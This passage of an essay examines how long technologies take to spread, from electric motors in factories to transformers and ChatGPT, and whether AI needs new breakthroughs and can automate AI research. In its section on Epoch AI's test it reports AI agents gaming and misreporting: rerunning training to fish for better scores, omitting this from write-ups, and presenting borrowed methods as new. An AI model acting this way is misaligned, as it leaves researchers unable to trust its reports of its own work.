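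Recent technologies have also had less time to show long lags. The data end in 2023, so no recorded 4G lag can exceed 14 years. A country that first gets 4G in 2030 will raise the average, but it isn't in the data yet.

In summarizing their results, Fink and colleagues report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but "after 2000" may be a mistake for "after 1950". The only technologies in their table that date from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Weighting each technology by its number of countries gives an average of about 55 years for those invented before 1950 and 17 years for all later ones.

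The general trend is still convincing because it appears across technologies from spinning machines to the internet. In the fitted curve, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years.

Wide use can come long after a technology first arrives in a country. Vietnam had personal computers well before 1994, but it took until that year to have as many per person as the United States had in 1980. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries used those they had adopted about 53 percent as intensively as rich countries did.

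### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

Electric motors show how long a technology can be in use before it makes much difference. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the power for machinery in American factories around 1900, but by 1929 electric motors provided 78 percent.

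A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

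The first factories to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of belts. The mill no longer had to be next to a river or a coal depot, but the work inside did not change. In 1891, large steam engines were still cheaper to run than motors in plants that needed a lot of power, so many owners had no reason to switch.

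Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Finally, they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Only this last step let factories place machines in the order the work required. It also meant that buildings no longer had to be stacked around an engine. History News Network, summarizing a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, describes manufacturers moving to single-floor factories with a motor for each worker. Reorganizing the factory brought a larger gain than the energy savings from electric drive, which were small according to *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*.

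Productivity figures that Devine reproduces show how late the gain came. Each column is set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Output per hour of labor | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.6 percent a year in the following decade. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by half in ten years. Electricity doesn't account for all of this growth, because assembly lines and new management methods spread in the same period, though motors made many of those changes easier.

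Some of the delay made financial sense. A company with a working steam engine and a five-story building would have had to write off both to get the full benefit of electric power, so it had reason to wait until they wore out. Some older plants were still using line shafts in the 1960s.

### From papers to patents

Another measure of the delay is how long it takes for a patent to cite a scientific paper. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, puts the average at ten years across the sciences.

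People sometimes cite a figure of more than eight years for AI. It comes from *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), which studied 1,747 papers on subjects such as fairness and privacy. These subjects are a small part of AI, and companies have less reason to patent a fairness test than a faster chip or a better recognition system.

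The figure is also shaky. The papers date from 2015 to 2022, so hardly any were at least eight years old, and patents had cited only 97 of them. To allow for papers that might still be cited later, Septiandri and colleagues used survival analysis, which estimates the chance of a first citation in each year after publication from the papers old enough to have reached that year. The estimate for the eighth year therefore relies on few papers, and a handful of citations can change it sharply. If only ten uncited papers remained and four were then cited, the estimated chance of a paper still being uncited would fall by 40 percent.

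The same study found that papers reached public code repositories, where programmers share software, after about one year. This is probably a better guide than patents to how quickly AI methods spread, since developers can use code without waiting for a patent. Neither measure shows that people outside research rely on the result.

IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that newly published groups of related patents on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, increased more in 2024 and 2025 together than in the preceding decade. This may reflect a rush to claim ideas as much as a shorter path from research to products.

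### From the transformer to 1.2 billion users

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. The demonstration was already convincing, because the transformer translated English into German and French better than earlier systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost five and a half years later, on November 30, 2022.

Much of that time went into making the networks larger. The biggest model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or roughly 14,000 times as many. It could write fluent paragraphs but often failed to do what the user wanted. Over the next two years OpenAI used people's ratings to train its models to follow instructions, then gave one a simple chat interface.

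Transformers were in wide use before ChatGPT, however. In October 2019, Google added one called BERT to its search engine and said it would help with about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. A huge number of people were therefore using a transformer little more than two years after the design was published, though few of them knew it. As with speech recognition on phones, Google only had to replace one part of a service that people already used.

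Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion across all its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, or about one person in seven worldwide. Growth has slowed from almost threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 to about 50 percent in the latest year, as one would expect with fewer people left to join.

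| Measured lag | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, 15 technologies | Invention | Adoption in a given country | 45 on average |
| Electric motors in US factories | First use, 1883 | 78% of power for machinery, 1929 | 46 |
| WIPO, all sciences | Scientific paper | First patent citation | 10 on average |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Responsible AI paper | First patent citation | More than 8 |
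| Transformer in web search | Paper, 2017 | Google's use of BERT, 2019 | 2 |
| Transformer in a chatbot | Paper, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Transformer in wide use | Paper, 2017 | 1.2 billion weekly users, 2026 | 9 |

According to WIPO, the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. But WIPO counts from the invention of the telegraph and the car, and from the release of ChatGPT as a finished product. Counted from the transformer paper, ChatGPT's spread took more than five years.

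That is still fast, but not a break from the long-run trend that Fink and colleagues fitted, which implies a lag of about nine years for a 2017 invention like the transformer. Measured from the popularization of backpropagation in 1986, the lag is 36 years, which makes AI unusually slow compared with the roughly 12 years the trend implies.

### Many users, fewer hours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, though the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

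About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out a weakness in this comparison in 2025. A computer cost thousands of dollars and most people who bought one used it a good deal, whereas anyone can try a chatbot once for free.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that about 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of 26 each. About 73 percent of the messages were unrelated to work, which leaves about seven work messages per person a week. The study excluded accounts that companies buy for their staff, so the true figure for work is higher.

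The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 the following month. About 55 percent used generative AI, but workers used it for only 5.7 percent of their working hours. They reported time savings equal to 1.6 percent of all hours worked. Even with no new users, the savings would reach 14 percent if people used it for half their working hours and saved time at the same rate.

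People may misjudge how much time AI tools save them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with them. The result may not apply to today's tools, which are much more capable than those of early 2025.

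Payroll records avoid this problem. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, to official data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, and the records through 2024 showed no clear effect on earnings or hours. A worker who finishes early may do more of something else, so the study doesn't rule out gains in the quantity or quality of work.

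Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7 percent in August 2025. Employees often use chatbots that their employer hasn't adopted, and the survey's question about producing goods or services may not count that use.

These figures show that shallow use was normal in 2025, but they are poor evidence of how deeply people use AI now. They all predate the strongest agents of 2026, which can finish far longer tasks on their own. One person using a tool that can do a day's work may matter more than twenty people using a chatbot.

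### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the deeper changes to take decades, and electrification is one of their main precedents. They argue that a new model can appear every few months, but people have to learn what it is good for, organizations have to rearrange their work around it, and laws have to establish who is responsible for its mistakes. Better models don't remove these delays, just as better motors didn't spare factories the work of redesigning their floor plans.

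They add that safety slows adoption most where errors do the most harm. Evidence from other regulated technologies supports this. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take an average of about 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval. Clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1 percent of their market. Robotaxis and medical AI are more like these technologies than like chatbots.

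Rules can also greatly affect how fast a technology spreads. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States, but only five in South Africa, partly because the approval process there was simpler. So the delay depends on more than the technology itself, and governments that want AI to spread faster can shorten it.

Critics of the electrification comparison point out that AI reaches people through equipment they already own. Factory owners had to buy motors and wait for power companies to build generating stations. A new language model needs data centers, but its users need only a phone or laptop and an internet connection. WIPO gives the same explanation for how quickly people adopted ChatGPT, contrasting it with electric cars, which need charging stations.

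This explains the number of users much better than the depth of use. A hospital can open a chatbot in a minute, but it may need years to change how its staff order tests and check results. Opening the chatbot without changing that work is like putting an electric motor on a factory's old drive shaft.

Unlike electric motors, capable AI systems may do some of the reorganizing themselves. An AI agent can write the software that connects two databases, move old records into a new format, draft training materials or answer employees' questions. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from such work. If work that took up a share s of a project's time becomes k times faster, the project takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time.

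Suppose an AI project at a hospital takes 30 months, with 12 spent on software and data and 18 on trials, contracts, approvals and staff training. Making the software and data work ten times faster would cut that part to 1.2 months, but the project would still take 19.2 months, and it would take 18 even if that work were instant. At a small online shop, software might account for 90 percent of a 30-month project, and the same speedup would cut the total to under six months.

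The integration argument is strong for businesses that already run mostly on software and much weaker for hospitals, courts and building sites. It could become stronger there if AI systems shortened the trials and negotiations, but institutions would have to trust those systems with the decisions that the delays are meant to protect.

New companies can avoid much of the problem because they can decide from the start which tasks to give to AI, much as the builder of a new factory in the 1920s could leave out the shafts. If these companies have lower costs, the economy can change without every older company reorganizing, because some will lose their customers first. How long that takes varies greatly by industry. A software company can lose its market within a few years, but a hospital would usually lose patients more slowly because new competitors must first be built and licensed.

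## Does further progress need another breakthrough, and could AI supply it?

A hospital could spend years reorganizing its work around existing AI models, even if they never improved. But forecasts of human-level AI depend on future improvements. Some researchers expect transformers, trained much as they are today, to reach human-level intelligence with more compute and steady refinement. Others think a new method is needed first. If they are right, the wait depends partly on how much AI systems can help find one.

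### What the present method may lack

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Davos in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

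The lack of continual learning is the easiest of these gaps to show. Today's models learn only during training, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. A chatbot that seems to remember a customer is usually reading saved notes. Training the model further on each day's work would let it keep learning, but this tends to damage what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.5 and correctly gives 1 when both its inputs are 1. A new example requires an output of 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on the new example alone pushes the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the neuron now gives 0.5 on the old example. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both right, but training reaches them only if it also includes the old example.

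Yann LeCun went further than Hassabis at the same meeting, saying that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because language is easy compared with the physical world. The models can pass the bar exam and write code, he argued, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He also complained that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". He thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what each possible action would cause. At his new company, AMI Labs, he hopes to train one on video to predict how objects behave instead of how every pixel changes.

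Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three inventors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning again. His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people, so a model that excels at competition problems can still make basic mistakes in ordinary programming. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He wants to combine deep learning with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026, saying he wanted to try research that was hard to do there.

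LeCun, Sutskever, Chollet and Tworek have all started companies to look for new methods, so they benefit if investors believe the current one is reaching its limits. Hassabis has less reason to make that claim, because his company sells the kind of model he considers insufficient.

Hassabis also gave AGI a 50 percent chance within the decade. That is optimistic if he means breakthroughs as large as deep learning. On the strict count, there is one breakthrough every 26 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 32 percent, and the chance of two or more is 6 percent. On the looser count, there has been one every seven years since AlexNet, which raises the chances to 76 and 42 percent. His forecast makes more sense if he means advances that meet the looser standard, but they would still have to address the specific gaps that remain before AGI.

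### The case for carrying on

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared alongside Hassabis and was far more confident in existing models. He predicted that they would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. AI is unlikely to meet the first deadline, January 2027. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents still fail about three-quarters of the time at complex code for running finished models.

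But the trend behind such confidence is real. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, tracks the length of task that the best models complete half the time. It rose from about 30 seconds of human work in 2022 to about 12 hours by May 2026, a factor of more than 1,400. No other design replaced the transformer in those years. The models may still have needed new ideas, since reasoning models, which the loose count includes as a breakthrough, arrived in the middle of the period.

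Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a September 2026 press briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without the breakthroughs Hassabis says are missing. Current models don't seem to meet even OpenAI's definition, since none of those Hong tested two months after the briefing was good enough to count as an employee at Epoch AI.

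Much of the disagreement is about whether workarounds are good enough. A model that keeps excellent notes may not need to change its weights, and a model trained on thousands of kinds of tasks may rarely encounter a new kind. Results from 2026 give some evidence on both points.

### From under 1 percent to 70 percent

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation launched in March 2026, tests AI systems on small interactive puzzles without giving them the rules or the goal. A system has to experiment, work out what the controls do and plan a solution. At launch, people could solve all the puzzles, while the best models scored under 1 percent.

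| System | Date | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, controls what it can remember and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and the run with that harness cost $26,000. Switching to OpenAI's harness raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's weights.

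*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly attributes the last 37 points to the harness, but its title overstates the point. Even on the standard harness, Astra did far better than any model in March. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*).

These scores count against the strongest claims about what language models can't do. While solving the puzzles, Astra wrote compact notes on how each one worked, such as which control moved which piece. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued for years that language models alone weren't enough and that AI needed explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the notes as a vindication. LeCun had said in January that current systems couldn't build a model that predicts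 consequences. Astra's notes do that for a puzzle with a few buttons, but a kitchen has no such tidy list of controls, so LeCun could still be right about robots. Marcus also expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended work, where nobody can quickly check the answer.

Independent teams made large gains with methods that anyone can inspect. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to each puzzle, for example by training briefly on the puzzle's examples. Test-time adaptation is a limited form of the fast learning that Hassabis found missing, but contestants were already using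 it in 2024.

### Proofs of old conjectures

Even more surprisingly, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann had proposed this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. Hassabis had said in January that AI could tackle unproved conjectures, but that coming up with important conjectures of its own would be much harder. The proof doesn't meet that harder standard, because the conjecture was Riemann's. But mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, so it is hard to believe that a system could find one just by recombining familiar steps.

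Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Each check is conclusive and takes little computing power. Testing a new training method, by contrast, takes a series of experiments, and the final one may require a very large model.

Proofs that nobody has formalized still need human scrutiny. OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model on October 6. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

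### A new method or a better version of the old one?

OpenAI has published little about how it achieved these gains. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't name a new method.

The main rumor is that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its results through the same layers several times. The Information reported this two days before the launch, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A 60-layer network that uses its middle 20 layers three times does as much calculation for each word as a 100-layer network but stores the weights of only 60 layers.

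Looping would be a modification of the transformer that researchers described in 2018 under the name Universal Transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report by saying that the depth of calculation in current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping can't have made Astra far deeper than GPT-4, a 2023 model, though it might still have helped Astra make better use of the same depth.

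Other evidence points to refinement. Raschka notes that Astra leads on an independent index of coding ability, but not by a wide margin, whereas a fundamentally better way of learning would probably have helped with coding as much as with puzzles. He also cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would let models practice using ordinary software by trial and error. More practice in more environments extends the method behind reasoning models.

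Based on what is publicly known, none of the gains of 2026 is a new fundamental breakthrough. A secret method couldn't qualify yet, because a breakthrough has to change how most of the field works. If OpenAI has found such a method, outsiders may recognize it only after a competitor publishes something similar.

The results weaken the case that progress must stop without a new method. They are weaker evidence that the present method can reach Hassabis's version of AGI, because the largest gains came on puzzles and proofs, where a system can check its answers.

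### Epoch AI's test of invention

Even if a new breakthrough is necessary, AI may be able to help people find it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether AI can invent a training method. In the test, a model has to match the gain from a recent human invention that it has never seen.

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to train a model on its own mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model receives feedback, such as an error message, which changes the words it would choose. Training then makes it more likely to choose the new words without the feedback. SDPO improves one stage of training, so it is far from a fundamental breakthrough.

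Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, enough to run eight chips for about sixteen days. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training time, and without the parts that broke the task's rules, it achieved 15 percent. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

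Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as new. A researcher would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

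Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original result, including Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so the models had trouble implementing a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

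The test covered one task and a few models. Its comparison with people was harsh, since SDPO was published because it worked. Many researchers who try to beat a strong method also fail, and nobody gave a group of them the same task and chips. The test shows that the agents couldn't reliably match a successful human project, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

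*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a different test with a similar result. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors reviewed both results and rejected them.

### Nearly half of the shorter tasks

OpenAI's own figures look much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

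These percentages can't be compared directly with Epoch's 15 percent, because OpenAI counted separate tasks that a researcher had picked out and described, while Epoch measured how far an agent got on a whole project without a plan. An agent that often completes single tasks may still rarely complete a whole project. If a project consisted of five tasks and an agent had an independent 46 percent chance of completing each, it would finish all five unaided only 2 percent of the time.

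People still provide most of the direction. In an earlier installment of its study, published in September, OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six kinds of AI research work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. That measure understates planning, because an important decision may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

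The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had expected this order of events, because they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

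In January 2026, an AI system called TTT-Discover made a piece of code used in AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said that the system used a strategy similar to that of the best people but executed it better.

There are early signs that AI is also contributing ideas. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. OpenAI hasn't said what the insights were, so outsiders can't judge whether they were new methods or well-chosen adjustments.

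### How faster experiments could shorten the wait

AI could bring the next breakthrough sooner by helping researchers test more ideas, even if it doesn't come up with the breakthrough itself. Suppose researchers test 200 ambitious ideas a year, and one in 4,000 leads to a fundamental breakthrough. They will wait an average of 20 years for one. If AI agents do enough of the coding and analysis for the same researchers to test 600 equally good ideas a year, the average wait falls to less than seven years.

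But the quality of the additional ideas matters a great deal. If the other 400 ideas are minor variations on published work, each with one-tenth the chance of success, the average wait falls only to about 17 years. Researchers may have a backlog of good ideas they never had time to try. If so, faster experiments would help at once, but once researchers had tried those ideas, progress would again depend on new ones.

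More experiments also need more compute. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its compute had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. If compute is fixed, testing three times as many ideas leaves a third as much for each. Those smaller experiments could miss the most important methods, as small experiments would have missed most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Agents could reduce this risk by testing each promising method at several sizes and measuring whether its advantage grows.

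Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" meant doing most of a task from a broad request, under supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to revise their dates, implied that AI's help alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If breakthroughs on the strict count sped up by the same factor, the chance of one within five years would rise from 17 to 28 percent. But METR measured improvement on benchmarks, which can speed up through better engineering even if new methods arrive no faster.

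Better AI could in turn speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI becomes better at producing the next. However, Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the published research and found only limited cases in which systems had improved the way they improve themselves, and none showed reliable acceleration. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence confidential, so the two assessments rest on different information.

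Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat Epoch's test. Newer models will have to be tested on newer papers, because a model that has read about a method can't show that it would have invented the method itself. Even a model that matched SDPO would only have equaled a useful improvement to one stage of training. A similar test for a fundamental breakthrough would have to wait until people made another one.
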